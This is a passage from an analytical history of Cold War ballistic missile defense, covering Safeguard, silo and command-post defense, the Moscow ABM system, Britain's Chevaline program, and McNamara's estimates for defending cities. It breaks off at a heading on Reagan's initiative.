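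The predicted Soviet force also arrived more slowly than the 1969 debate had assumed. In the Department of Defense's *FY 73 Safeguard Rationale* (1972), officials counted 288 SS-9 launchers and saw signs that construction of more had stopped, although the Soviet Union was building about 100 silos of new types. Their most severe projection reduced an undefended Minuteman force to 300 missiles by 1975, but the others did not do so until 1978 or later. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members had helped lead the opposition to Safeguard, alleged that the administration had conceded in a classified statement that the danger would not come until the 1980s or beyond.

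### One radar at each site

Opponents had a stronger argument against Safeguard's design. According to FAS, they conceded that a determined Soviet buildup could eventually threaten Minuteman, but objected that Safeguard relied on a few large, expensive radars. Each site depended on a single missile site radar to guide its interceptors. This made sense for Sentinel, which was designed to stop a handful of Chinese warheads, but a Soviet attack could destroy the radar first and leave a whole field of silos undefended.

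The Army knew this and asked for two radars at each site, but did not get them. A second radar would have provided a backup and a second line of sight. The second line of sight mattered because a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, including one from Safeguard's own Spartan interceptors, could blind a radar to part of the sky.

Of the 23 system tests the Army had run by February 1972, 19 succeeded, two partly succeeded and two failed. But the interceptors carried no explosive warheads, and Spinardi found that few people involved thought the tests reproduced the conditions of a large nuclear attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, told the administration that the system would meet its specifications but would contribute very little to its military missions. Kissinger reported to Nixon that, according to one Army analysis, the first two sites would save only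 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack.

The cost of each missile saved depends heavily on which estimate is right. In 1970 the Pentagon estimated that all twelve sites would cost $11.7 billion, excluding about $1.2 billion in Atomic Energy Commission costs. Its figures imply that fewer than 100 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by 1,400 accurate warheads without a defense, and about 200 would survive with one. Dividing the cost of the whole program by the hundred or so missiles saved gives somewhat over $100 million each. Counting only a third of the cost, because only four of the twelve sites were in Minuteman fields, gives about $40 million. The Army analysis implies a far higher cost. Doty reported that $4 billion had gone into the system between the Senate vote and the spring of 1972, or $200 million for each of 20 missiles.

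The ABM Treaty stopped further expansion before the Malmstrom site was far along, leaving the United States with Grand Forks. That site had 30 Spartan and 70 Sprint interceptors to defend a field of 150 Minuteman missiles. The Army declared it fully operational around the end of September 1975. On October 2 the House of Representatives voted to deactivate it, and the Senate agreed in November, allowing only the long-range perimeter radar to keep running. The interceptors left service in February 1976.

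Congress had reason to think the site was worth little. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger had said in 1974 that the Army would run it at full capacity for only a year, and Pentagon witnesses confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. Spinardi adds that the treaty removed the remaining argument for the expense, since Grand Forks could no longer become the first part of a larger system. Its closure showed that a single-radar site with 100 interceptors was a poor way to defend Minuteman, but did not show whether a system designed for silos would do better.

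### Smaller radars and hidden interceptors

The Pentagon had begun work on such a system, called Hardsite, while it was still building Safeguard. Hardsite would have used cheaper radars in larger numbers, and in 1972 officials thought they could begin deploying it in 1978 or 1979. York agreed that a purpose-built defense would be considerably more likely to protect silos. But he told the Senate that the versions most likely to work were also by far the most expensive, because adding radars for each group of silos raised both the cost and the chance of success. He thought no version could restore the confidence that simple concrete silos had once provided.

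The Army applied the idea to the MX missile. Its Low Altitude Defense System (LoADS), later renamed Sentry, was a small radar with a few short-range nuclear interceptors. President Carter had adopted the "shell game" plan, under which 200 MX missiles would move among 4,600 shelters, 23 for each missile. LoADS units would also hide in the shelters, so the system would not depend on a large radar in a known place, as Safeguard had.

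Concealment made each interception far more valuable. An attacker has to send 23 warheads, one to each shelter, to be sure of aiming at a single missile. The defenders know which shelter holds the missile and can ignore the other 22 warheads. If they can stop the first warhead aimed at that shelter, the attacker has to send two to each shelter, or 46 in total. Across the whole force, one interception per missile would raise the number of warheads needed from 4,600 to 9,200. This is preferential defense with the added benefit that the missiles are hidden.

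A leak about where the missiles were would also have ruined the protection from both the shelters and the interceptors, and the ABM Treaty banned mobile interceptors and radars. President Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981. A presidential commission recommended in 1983 that the MX go into existing Minuteman silos, and the Army's program ended without a deployment.

### Silo defense with smaller arsenals

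Later arms reductions helped the defender because they left the attacker with fewer warheads to spare. Cimbala and Lowther estimated that a Russian attack on the 400 American Minuteman III missiles would take 800 to 900 warheads, including those aimed at launch control centers. If defenses raised the number needed to four warheads per silo, the silos alone would require 1,600, more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side.

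They then modeled nuclear exchanges between the United States and Russia at limits of 1,550, 1,000 and 500 warheads, with and without defenses for silos. In each case they varied whether forces were on high or everyday alert, and whether the country attacked launched on warning or rode out the attack. More land-based missiles survived with defenses, which follows from the assumption that interceptors made silos more survivable. But defenses did not change the basic balance. With or without them, both countries kept enough warheads on submarines and bombers to destroy the attacker as a modern society, although this became harder as the limits fell toward 500.

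Cimbala and Lowther nevertheless called the strategic logic for defending ICBMs "overwhelming". They argued that even a mediocre defense makes an attacker less confident and gives leaders less reason to launch their missiles before losing them. Their model supports the more modest conclusion that silo defense would be useful insurance for countries that already have other secure forces. They acknowledged that the cost would burden Russia and that either country could make its missiles mobile instead. Russia already has mobile missiles, which the model leaves undefended.

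### Whether submarines or early launch would do instead

York thought the United States could do without the insurance. He told the Senate that finding and destroying 30 or 40 submarines at once was "about as impossible as anything can be", so the submarine force could deter an attack by itself, and bombers reinforced it. Even if a Soviet attack destroyed 95 percent of Minuteman, the 50 remaining missiles would be enough unless the Soviet Union also had an excellent missile defense. He thought the best way to prevent that was a treaty banning such defenses on both sides.

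York's claim about 50 missiles depends on how much damage is enough to deter an attack. Fifty missiles with one warhead each would fall well short of McNamara's standard for assured destruction. York relied instead on the judgment of McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". He also noted that MIRVs could multiply the surviving missiles' warheads by three and perhaps by ten. That would strengthen retaliation, but it would also make each silo a more valuable target and give the United States more warheads to use against Soviet silos.

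Wohlstetter objected to relying on so few kinds of weapon. Submarines, bombers and silos have different weaknesses, and an attacker who has to defeat all of them faces a much harder problem. He thought communication with submarines was especially difficult to protect. He also considered it wasteful to buy and operate a thousand missiles so that a few dozen would survive. York answered that the United States had built three kinds of force in the 1950s because nobody knew which would work, and that by 1971 it was clear the submarines did.

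York's argument about submarines explains well what deters a deliberate attack, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the silos, because vulnerable missiles still give both sides the incentives to strike early that Schelling described. A government that agrees with York about submarines has good reason to retire vulnerable silo missiles, or at least to decide in advance that it can tolerate losing them.

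Several senators and physicists who opposed Safeguard suggested launching the missiles on radar warning instead. Wohlstetter called this a long step backward. He argued that a country willing to do it would not need silos, submarines or any other protection, and that the policy would increase the chance of nuclear war by mistake. He said the order to launch at Soviet cities was the last decision anyone should hand to a computer.

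Early launch might also fail against a real attack. Some analysts feared a "pin-down" attack, in which warheads exploding above the Minuteman fields would keep the missiles in their silos until more warheads arrived to destroy them. Panofsky thought this would take far more missiles, and far more confidence in them, than the Soviet Union could have. If he was right, launch under attack could save most of the force, but only if leaders decided within minutes based on sensor data.

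Safeguard did not entirely remove this time pressure. Kissinger warned Nixon that submarine-launched missiles might arrive with only 3 to 15 minutes of warning, so the President might have to give the defense commander advance authority to fire nuclear interceptors. Spartan explosions could also disable Minuteman missiles on their way up, so a commander could not freely combine interception with early launch. But a false alarm would be less dangerous if it led to the launch of interceptors, which would explode in or above the atmosphere over North America, than if it led to the launch of Minuteman missiles, which would start a nuclear war.

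## Defending command posts and capitals

Wohlstetter pointed out that missiles surviving an attack cannot be used to retaliate unless leaders can order their launch. Strategists call it "decapitation" when an attacker tries to prevent that order by killing a country's leaders or destroying the headquarters and communications they use to control nuclear weapons.

Decapitation takes far fewer warheads than destroying the weapons. Attacking 1,000 silos with two warheads each would take 2,000 warheads and leave the submarines at sea untouched. The nuclear command system (the sensors, communications, facilities, procedures and people through which a country controls its nuclear weapons) depended on far fewer places: the capital, some military headquarters, and the transmitters that reached missile crews, bombers and submarines. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution,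 estimated in 1981 that 50 nuclear weapons would probably be enough to leave the United States unable to direct its strategic forces coherently. Hermann, reviewing Soviet-American crisis stability later in the decade, thought that even sabotage or jamming could disrupt command systems in a major crisis.

Suppose 3,000 warheads would survive on submarines, but an attack on the command system leaves only a one-in-ten chance that the order to fire gets through. Retaliation would average 300 warheads, but the attacker would face either all 3,000 or, nine times in ten, nothing or a few uncoordinated launches. Those odds should frighten any government in peacetime, but one that already expected an attack might see striking first as its best chance of survival. A vulnerable command system is therefore mainly a danger to crisis stability.

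Leaders might also have very little time to act. Kissinger had warned Nixon that submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes, and in January 1970 the Department of Defense added that a Soviet weapon traveling part of the way in orbit would give essentially no useful warning once it began its descent.

### Arguments over defending command

The main benefit of defending command posts and capitals is that it gives leaders more time to decide. Nixon wrote in the *Ballistic Missile Defense* chapter of his 1971 foreign policy report that an attack on the national command authorities could gravely endanger the country's ability to respond in a way that fitted the nature, scale and source of the attack. A President who expects to survive the first few minutes can wait to learn whether a warning is real, who fired, and how much. He also has less reason to launch on warning or to authorize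 officers in advance to fire without him.

*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit that produced the ABM Treaty, said that interceptors at Washington would stop a small or accidental attack and complicate a large one. It said the interceptors' radars would also help leaders assess what was happening.

Doty, Panofsky, Richard Garwin and Jack Ruina had examined these claims in June 1970 in *Analysis of Alternative ABM Limitations in SALT*, which the National Security Archive later published. They assumed a Washington defense with about 100 interceptors and doubted that it would reliably gain even a few minutes, because Soviet planners could aim more warheads at the city and fire them together, as the United States already planned to do against Moscow.

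The scientists thought the defense would give a little protection against accidents, but only if the stray missile was heading for Washington and carried few decoys. Defending the city might cancel this benefit, because the additional Soviet missiles aimed at Washington would make an accidental launch toward the city more likely. They thought the defense had almost no value against blackmail by a small nuclear power, since such a power could threaten another American city.

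Another objection applies even if interceptors work perfectly. A command post that can order retaliation can also order a first strike, or direct a nuclear war lasting weeks. Kissinger's office saw an advantage in protected command because it would let the President consider responses short of all-out nuclear war. To a critic, this makes nuclear war look manageable and therefore more likely. European governments had reacted this way to American missile defense plans in the late 1960s. *Ballistic Missile Defense and the Atlantic Alliance* (Yost, 1982) recounts that many Europeans thought missile defense had more to do with fighting wars than with deterring them. In 1980, President Carter's Presidential Directive 59 called for American command that could keep working through a long war and for the ability to attack Soviet military command, a combination that could easily look threatening to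 Moscow.

The objection is weaker where it concerns first strikes. A government can order a surprise attack from an undefended capital because the capital is not yet under attack. Protected command helps an aggressor only later, by letting it absorb a weakened retaliation and keep fighting, and this matters much less if the aggressor lacks the weapons to destroy most of its opponent's forces. Hermann reported general agreement among specialists that stability would improve if both superpowers were confident that their command systems, as well as their weapons, could survive an attack. Confidence on both sides is important because a country that protects its own command while targeting its opponent's has more incentive to attempt decapitation.

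### Bunkers, aircraft, delegation and Perimeter

Both superpowers relied mainly on methods other than interceptors to keep command working. The simplest was to bury command posts. From 1966 the American and Canadian air defense command worked inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, under hundreds of meters of granite. A bunker protects the staff already inside, but leaders have to reach it in time, its antennas and cables are more fragile than its rooms, and a sufficiently large and accurate warhead can destroy it.

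A ballistic missile cannot be aimed at a command plane whose position the attacker does not know. The US Strategic Air Command kept such a plane, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times from February 1961 to July 1990, with a general or admiral aboard. From 1967 its crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. But a plane can stay up only as long as its fuel and engines allow, and the officer on board can order a launch only if someone has given him the authority.

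Delegation gives officers that authority in advance. If they can fire after the President's death, an attacker gains much less by killing him. The drawback is that more people can start a nuclear war, and instructions written beforehand may not suit the attack that comes. The White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record Clark Clifford, the Secretary of Defense, describing to President Johnson the standing instructions for releasing nuclear weapons if the President had died or could not be found. The instructions provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, and Clifford recommended changing them. Under those instructions, a Soviet attack that killed the President could have led the United States to destroy China even if China had taken no part in the attack.

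The Soviet Union combined delegation with automatic equipment in Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It tested the system in 1984 and put it on duty the next year. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis to give advance permission to launch. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for two further signs: the loss of all contact with the General Staff, and sensor readings of light, radiation and ground shock that indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both appeared, the crew would fire rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The United States had a simpler version from the 1960s until 1991, with transmitters on a few Minuteman missiles, but people still had to decide to use it.

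Perimeter gave a Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning a reason to wait, because his own death would no longer prevent retaliation. But retaliation would then depend on a few isolated officers and on sensors that no one could test under real conditions. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it could not deter opponents who did not know it existed. It became widely known in the West only in 1993, through Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer.

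Bunkers, aircraft, delegation and Perimeter all make retaliation more certain without stopping any incoming warheads, so they easily pass the test by effect unless the opponent's retaliation depends on killing leaders. They also cover some dangers that interceptors can't stop, such as sabotage, jamming and intrusion into computer networks. Interceptors around a capital are harder to judge. A capital is both a command post and a large city, so under the test by target the same interceptors count as both stabilizing and destabilizing.

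### The defenses around Moscow

Moscow is the only capital where either superpower built such a defense. When McNamara described it to President Johnson in late 1966, American intelligence had seen six complexes under construction and a seventh where work had stopped. They stood on a ring of older anti-aircraft sites about 45 nautical miles from the city center. Each complex had 16 launchers and two sets of radars, so the full system would have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. Larger radars to the southwest and northwest would probably detect incoming missiles first.

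The interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, was a large, slow-accelerating missile that probably intercepted warheads above the atmosphere, as Spartan did. American analysts had found no short-range Soviet interceptor like Sprint to stop warheads that got past it. Reloading a launcher would take 10 to 30 minutes, probably too long to help in a single battle. The intelligence agencies concluded that the system would work well against a small attack by the missiles then in service, but could not cope with a very heavy one. They also found that it did not cover every direction from which Polaris submarines could fire.

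McNamara responded by adding far more warheads than were needed to overcome this system. He explained that American knowledge of Soviet missile defense was sketchy and that he had to plan as if the Soviet Union would defend its other major cities by the early 1970s. He was worried partly because of a second Soviet system, spread across the northwest of the country, that some analysts took for a missile defense and others for a defense against bombers. The American buildup was therefore a response to a possible nationwide missile defense, which the Soviet Union did not build.

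Moscow's system, known as A-35, turned out smaller than McNamara expected. The four scientists counted 64 launchers in 1970 and judged that the American force, even after large reductions, could easily make up for its effects. They worried more that it would feed suspicion that the Soviet Union was secretly adding interceptors or upgrading its air defenses. A-35's successor, A-135, went on duty in 1995 with a new radar and 100 interceptors, 32 long-range and 68 short-range. Russia later retired the long-range ones.

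### The Moscow criterion

A defense that barely affected the United States was a serious problem for Britain. In the 1970s Britain had four Polaris submarines and could rely on having one at sea, with 16 missiles. Each missile carried three warheads that could not be aimed separately. They flew close together, so a single nuclear explosion above the atmosphere might destroy all three.

As a simplified example, suppose Moscow has 64 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. Against 1,000 separate American warheads, they would stop about 45. Against 16 British missiles whose warheads were bunched closely enough for one interceptor to destroy them all, the defense could fire four interceptors at each missile's warheads, leaving about a one-in-eight chance that at least one missile got through. But if each British missile replaced one warhead with eight decoys that the radars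 could not tell from warheads, and the objects were spread far enough apart that each interceptor could destroy only one, the defense would have to choose among 160 objects and would stop only about 9 of the 32 warheads.

| Attack on Moscow | Warheads sent | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| American, separate warheads | 1,000 | about 955 |
| British, three bunched warheads per missile | 48 | usually none |
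| British, two warheads and eight decoys per missile | 32 | about 23 |

Britain responded with a secret program called Chevaline, which followed this reasoning. British engineers replaced the three warheads on each missile with two that could withstand nearby nuclear explosions, and added a maneuvering carrier that released advanced decoys. By Yost's account, the program cost nearly £1 billion between 1973 and 1980. It entered service in 1982.

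Yost asked why Britain spent so much when it could have aimed at undefended targets. The British government acknowledged that its target list might include other cities, along with dams, refineries, shipyards and nuclear reactors. Yost concluded that officials were guarding against future improvements in Soviet defenses. The "Moscow criterion" also explains part of the spending. It required that British missiles be able to get through to the Soviet capital even without American help. In a document published by the National Security Archive, one of Kissinger's aides described the British as wanting assured penetration of the Moscow defenses "in an extreme 'go it alone scenario'".

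Not everyone in the British government accepted the criterion. Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a history by an anti-nuclear campaign group, describes a meeting that Prime Minister James Callaghan held with three ministers on 28 October 1977. Denis Healey, the Chancellor, doubted that Chevaline was worth more money, and David Owen, the Foreign Secretary, argued that British forces did not need to be able to destroy Moscow. The ministers agreed to study whether the criterion was valid, and Chevaline went ahead. Owen's position would have made the Soviet interceptors almost irrelevant to Britain without any new equipment, but it would also have made the British threat less frightening.

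When a defense is judged by its effect, whether defending leaders undermines an opponent's retaliation depends on whether the opponent has decided to threaten leaders. Britain described its targets as "key aspects of Soviet state power", which meant above all the leadership and government in Moscow. Interceptors that protected the Soviet command system therefore weakened British retaliation even if they protected no civilians.

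France faced the same defenses with a similarly small force. In the late 1960s analysts predicted that Soviet interceptors would leave the French missiles with no credibility, and the French government welcomed the ABM Treaty because it limited the Moscow system to a size France could overcome. France's new submarine missile, the M4, would carry several warheads, and an official in charge of military nuclear work said they would separate far enough that no interceptor could destroy more than one. Yost noted that French planners expected to need no more than seven or eight missile submarines, an estimate that assumed Soviet defenses would stay manageable.

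Soviet leaders had reason to value this effect. In a June 1970 memorandum listed in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Kissinger reported that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defenses to protection against third-country attacks. Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China." beside it. Two years later, Kissinger's office expected critics of the treaty to complain that the Moscow defense was useful against China, Britain and France.

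Britain's submarines were hidden at sea, so the Moscow defenses gave it no reason to fire early in a crisis. They did give it a reason to build Chevaline, at great expense, which makes the program a case of arms-race instability without much crisis instability. *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, raises the possibility that a credible new defense around Moscow would reopen the question of what the British force is for, though a shortage of money may keep Russia from building one.

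### The site Washington never built

The Nixon administration planned to defend Washington too, and was careful about how it described the plan. At a National Security Council meeting on March 5, 1969, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, called protection of the National Command Authority a very important problem (National Security Council 1969). Nixon told the meeting to stop saying "Washington, D.C." and to use "National Command Authority" instead. Packard then said that the modified Sentinel system would leave no option to defend major cities with short-range interceptors, "except Washington". The term "National Command Authority" made the site a command post under the test by target, though the interceptors would also have protected the city's residents.

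By January 1970 the Pentagon expected the equipment at Washington to be ready in January 1977. In 1970 the United States proposed to the Soviet Union that each side defend only its capital. The National Security Archive suggests that Kissinger expected a refusal. The Soviet Union, which already had interceptors around Moscow, accepted, leaving the administration with a proposal it could not carry out at home.

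In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Packard) to President Nixon* (1970), Packard reported strong opposition in Congress to defending Washington and asked for freedom to put the American site elsewhere. He preferred the north-central states, where the missile fields and their control centers were. He conceded that a system the size of Moscow's would be too small to protect those forces from a heavy attack, but thought the United States could expand it if the Soviet Union cheated.

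The four scientists had foreseen that it would be politically hard to explain why a defense that worked should protect only the capital, while the Soviet equivalent covered its country's most populous region. They estimated that the site would cost about $4.5 billion, not counting its warheads, and might stop 10 to 50 of more than 2,000 Soviet warheads. By that estimate, it was too small to weaken Soviet retaliation, so it passed the test when judged by effect, but it was also too small to do much to protect American command.

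They also expected endless argument over whether the two capitals' defenses were equal, because their geography, radars and interceptors differed, and they expected each side's improvements to alarm the other. Their first choice was to ban missile defenses. Failing that, they would have let the Soviet Union keep its 64 launchers while the United States built nothing. They recommended a Washington site only if both options were impossible, though they still preferred it to a small defense of Minuteman.

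The ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each to build a missile defense site at its capital. Kissinger's office argued that a Washington site would cost only about $100 million more than the abandoned Malmstrom site, because the Army could reuse many of Malmstrom's components. It also predicted that critics would call the site a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Congress and parts of the national security establishment lacked enthusiasm for it. Congress never funded the site. After Congress closed the Grand Forks site, Moscow had the only defense against intercontinental missiles in either country for nearly thirty years.

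## Defending cities

As the Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President Johnson to defend American cities too. McNamara answered them in a memorandum, where he estimated how many Americans a city defense would save if the Soviet Union did not respond and how many it would save if the Soviet Union built more missiles.

The memorandum is undated, but McNamara probably finished it in December 1966, since it comes from a Pentagon file for November and December of that year. It recommends a light missile defense, an idea he raised with Johnson in Austin, Texas, on December 6. An earlier draft, the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), is dated December 2 and opposes missile defense for any purpose, even against China. Another version followed the memorandum on January 17, 1967.

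### McNamara's estimates

The proposed system, Nike-X, used the Spartan and Sprint interceptors that later went into Safeguard. McNamara compared two versions. Posture A, which the Joint Chiefs wanted, would cost $9.9 billion to cover the whole country thinly and add Sprint interceptors at the 25 largest cities. Posture B would cost $19.4 billion and defend 50 cities more heavily. He expected the actual costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher. Either version would also need better defenses against bombers and more fallout shelters, because an attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the fallout in.

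His staff projected both countries' forces to 1976 and estimated how many millions of Americans would die in an all-out war:

| American defense | Soviet Union strikes first | Soviet Union strikes first, after adding missiles | United States strikes first | United States strikes first, after Soviet Union adds missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Posture A (25 cities) | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
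| Posture B (50 cities) | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

These figures assume that the interceptors work well, so the argument does not depend on the technical doubts that McNamara also raised. They include deaths from blast and fallout but not from fires, disease or social collapse. McNamara warned that small differences in the forces or the pattern of attack would change the figures greatly.

McNamara thought the defense would force the Soviet Union to respond because it would weaken Soviet retaliation. After an American first strike, Soviet retaliation would still kill 80 million Americans without a defense, but 5 million with Posture B, and a Soviet government could no longer be sure that this would deter Washington. In the memorandum's example, the Soviet Union responds with 200 mobile missiles against Posture A or 650 against Posture B, and American deaths return to between 70 and 90 million.

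The Joint Chiefs accepted McNamara's cost estimates but not his prediction that the Soviet Union would react. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, said that no one could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. He argued that new missiles would divert Soviet resources and that Soviet planners could not be sure which warheads would get through. He estimated that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not react, and cited an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate that supported his view.

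If the Soviet Union strikes first, the table shows 10 million fewer American deaths with Posture A and 25 million fewer with Posture B, even after a Soviet response to the defense. McNamara wrote that the damage would not fall "in any meaningful sense", which is hard to accept when the difference is 25 million lives. His better argument was that the competition would not stop after one Soviet response. He told Johnson in Austin that the two countries would escalate for two decades, at a cost of $30 to $40 billion each, and end up no better off. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that York made the same point when Johnson consulted his science advisers. York said the defense would put fewer lives at risk if it were the last move in the arms race, but that it would not be.

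Time's *The Missing Card* gave the public a simpler version of the argument. It reported that a Soviet surprise attack would kill at least 120 million Americans with a thin defense and 30 million with a thick one, but that McNamara expected the toll to return to 120 million once the Soviet Union built more warheads.

### What a Soviet response would cost

McNamara also estimated what the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset each dollar of American defense. The answer depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders believed they had to be able to kill in retaliation:

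| American deaths the Soviet Union thinks will deter | Soviet cost per dollar of American defense |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

People who say that offense is cheaper than defense usually have the first row in mind. But McNamara's standard for deterring the Soviet Union required being able to kill at least a fifth of its population. A fifth to a quarter of the American population at the time was about 40 to 50 million people. A Soviet government with the same standard would have had to spend about as much to offset an American defense as the United States spent on it. McNamara told Johnson in Austin that he expected the Soviet Union to aim for about 80 million, which is beyond the last row. Taken at face value, the ratios imply that maintaining the ability to kill that many would have cost the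 Soviet Union far more than the defense cost the United States.

His case therefore relied more on the Soviet Union's determination than on any cost advantage it had. He wrote that the Soviet Union had the technical and economic capacity to offset any American defense, "provided they are determined to maintain their deterrent against us". A poorer country might also spend heavily to keep its ability to retaliate, as Britain did with Chevaline.

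The Joint Chiefs sometimes used the same reasoning when they wanted offensive weapons. Later in the Austin meeting, General John McConnell, the head of the Air Force, supported work on a new ICBM by saying that $2.5 million spent on offense could force the Soviet Union to spend $80 million on defense. McNamara pointed out that he had been saying the same thing about missile defense.

### The action-reaction speech

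McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said that if the United States built a heavy defense, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to increase its offensive forces until it had cancelled the advantage. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (quoted in the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*). *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) reported him saying that an enemy could defeat any interceptor system then feasible by sending more real or dummy warheads than the interceptors could handle. A heavy shield would cost about $40 billion, and McNamara thought it would not significantly improve American security.

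In the same speech he announced Sentinel, the $5 billion light defense against China. Political pressure had pushed him toward it, but the memorandum also made a military case. Without a defense, 25 Chinese missiles might kill 5 million Americans and 75 might kill 10 million, compared with estimates of zero and 1 million with one. China was many years from having enough missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. A light defense would also help against accidental launches and nuclear blackmail, protect some Minuteman missiles, and perhaps push the Soviet Union toward negotiations.

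Johnson's science advisers were mostly unconvinced. George Kistiakowsky said that China could put missiles on submarines instead, or explode a "dirty" bomb 50 miles offshore. Jerome Wiesner thought ordinary deterrence was enough, because forty 10-megaton weapons could cause 150 to 200 million Chinese casualties. McNamara himself called the choice "marginal" at that meeting. He also warned that a missile defense, once begun, would be virtually impossible to stop. In the memorandum he predicted that unprotected places, such as Tampa, Birmingham and Sacramento, would demand a defense too. Senator William Fulbright told reporters the thin system would "be thick before long".

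The light defense would also have weakened Soviet retaliation somewhat. McNamara estimated that in 1974 it would cut American deaths from 80 million to 65 million if the Soviet Union did nothing to counter it. He thought Moscow could offset this cheaply, and 65 million deaths would surely have deterred Washington anyway. Judged by its effect, the light defense would have done little harm to the balance between the superpowers.

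A city defense would have had a much greater effect on the balance with China. A system that reduced 10 million deaths to 1 million would have removed most of China's ability to retaliate, and McNamara considered that an advantage. He told the January meeting that he would worry more about the American bombing of North Vietnam if China had long-range missiles. Wiesner added that the first Chinese missiles would be unprotected, in known locations, and easy to destroy if a launch seemed imminent. China therefore had the same reasons to build more missiles, and to launch them early, that McNamara attributed to the Soviet Union. He thought the United States could ignore those reasons because China was weak.

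### Kosygin's reply

Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the idea that a defense could be provocative. *Why a Missile Defense?* (Ford, 1969), by the Republican leader in the House, quotes him telling a London press conference in February 1967 that defensive systems "are not the cause of the arms race" and that they prevent people's deaths. He said an anti-missile system might cost more than an offensive one but was meant to save lives, and he disliked theorists who compared weapons by the cost of killing a person.

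He was sharper in private, asking the British foreign secretary, George Brown, what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way" (State Department, *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs*, 1967). But he did not dispute McNamara's argument that defenses on one side stimulate new offensive weapons on the other, and said he fully understood it. He objected to stopping defenses while leaving offensive weapons alone, because he thought the money saved would go into more offensive weapons.

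Kosygin and Johnson met that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records Kosygin saying that the root of the tension was offensive weapons, which both sides had developed "beyond reason". McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons over lunch, and Johnson repeated the offer that afternoon. Kosygin said he was still shocked by McNamara's claim that offense was cheaper than defense. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he still objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defenses.

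McNamara answered the moral complaint by arguing that a defense saves lives only if the other side doesn't change its forces. Kosygin had the stronger argument about money. Gwertzman reported that the administration would improve and expand its offensive missile force instead of buying a heavy defense. Five years later, the Soviet Union accepted limits on defenses in a package that also froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads they carried.

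### Live Americans and dead Russians

In 1969 Donald Brennan, a mathematician and arms-control specialist at the Hudson Institute, attacked the idea that each side should want the other to be able to destroy it. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Case for Missile Defense*, he argued that the United States should prefer live Americans to dead Russians whenever it had the choice. Soviet leaders presumably had the reverse preference, he reasoned, so the two governments had a common interest in staying alive. Brennan is usually credited with shortening "mutual assured destruction" to MAD, which he meant as a criticism.

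Brennan wanted to replace McNamara's fixed standard of damage with a relative one, under which the United States should be able to do at least as much harm to the Soviet Union as the Soviet Union could do to it. This standard was met whether each side could kill 75 million people or 10 million, so both could spend their money on defenses without either losing the ability to retaliate in kind. Ford quotes him as saying that with "at least modest intelligence on both sides" there need be no arms race and no great increase in spending. By Brennan's account, Kosygin's view of defense was very common in the Soviet Union, so the Soviet reaction that McNamara feared might never come.

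McNamara's table shows why the two men disagreed. If Soviet leaders required the ability to kill 44 million Americans, they had to respond to Posture A, but if they required only the ability to match whatever the United States could do, they might have built their own defense instead. Nobody in Washington knew which standard they used, or whether they used one at all. According to the State Department, Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, thought that one should not underestimate how much Soviet leaders felt "under the gun", and frightened governments tend to demand more than parity.

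Brennan's plan also has to be safe during the years when the defenses are incomplete. Equal damage is a safe standard only if both sides suffer it no matter who strikes first. Kent later found in his models that partial defenses on both sides could instead favor the side that struck first, by letting it stop most of a weakened retaliation. Brennan could answer that good management would avoid that stage, but the management would have to be better than "modest".

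Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, and Keith Payne made a more aggressive case in their 1980 article *Victory Is Possible*. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to defend Western Europe, and they argued that no one would believe this promise from a President who expected 100 million American deaths as a result. They also argued that assured destruction gave him no sensible plan if deterrence failed. They proposed combining attacks on Soviet weapons with civil, air and missile defense, which they thought could hold American deaths to about 20 million, a level from which the country could recover.

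Gray and Payne were right that a vulnerable country has trouble making believable threats to protect its allies. But McNamara expected Moscow to fear just such a plan to destroy Soviet missiles first and intercept the rest. He estimated that an American first strike with Posture A in place would leave 15 million Americans dead, close to Gray and Payne's figure. If the defense made American threats more believable to the Soviet Union, it would also have made an American first strike more believable, giving the Soviet Union more reason to build missiles or to launch them early.

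### Reagan's initiative

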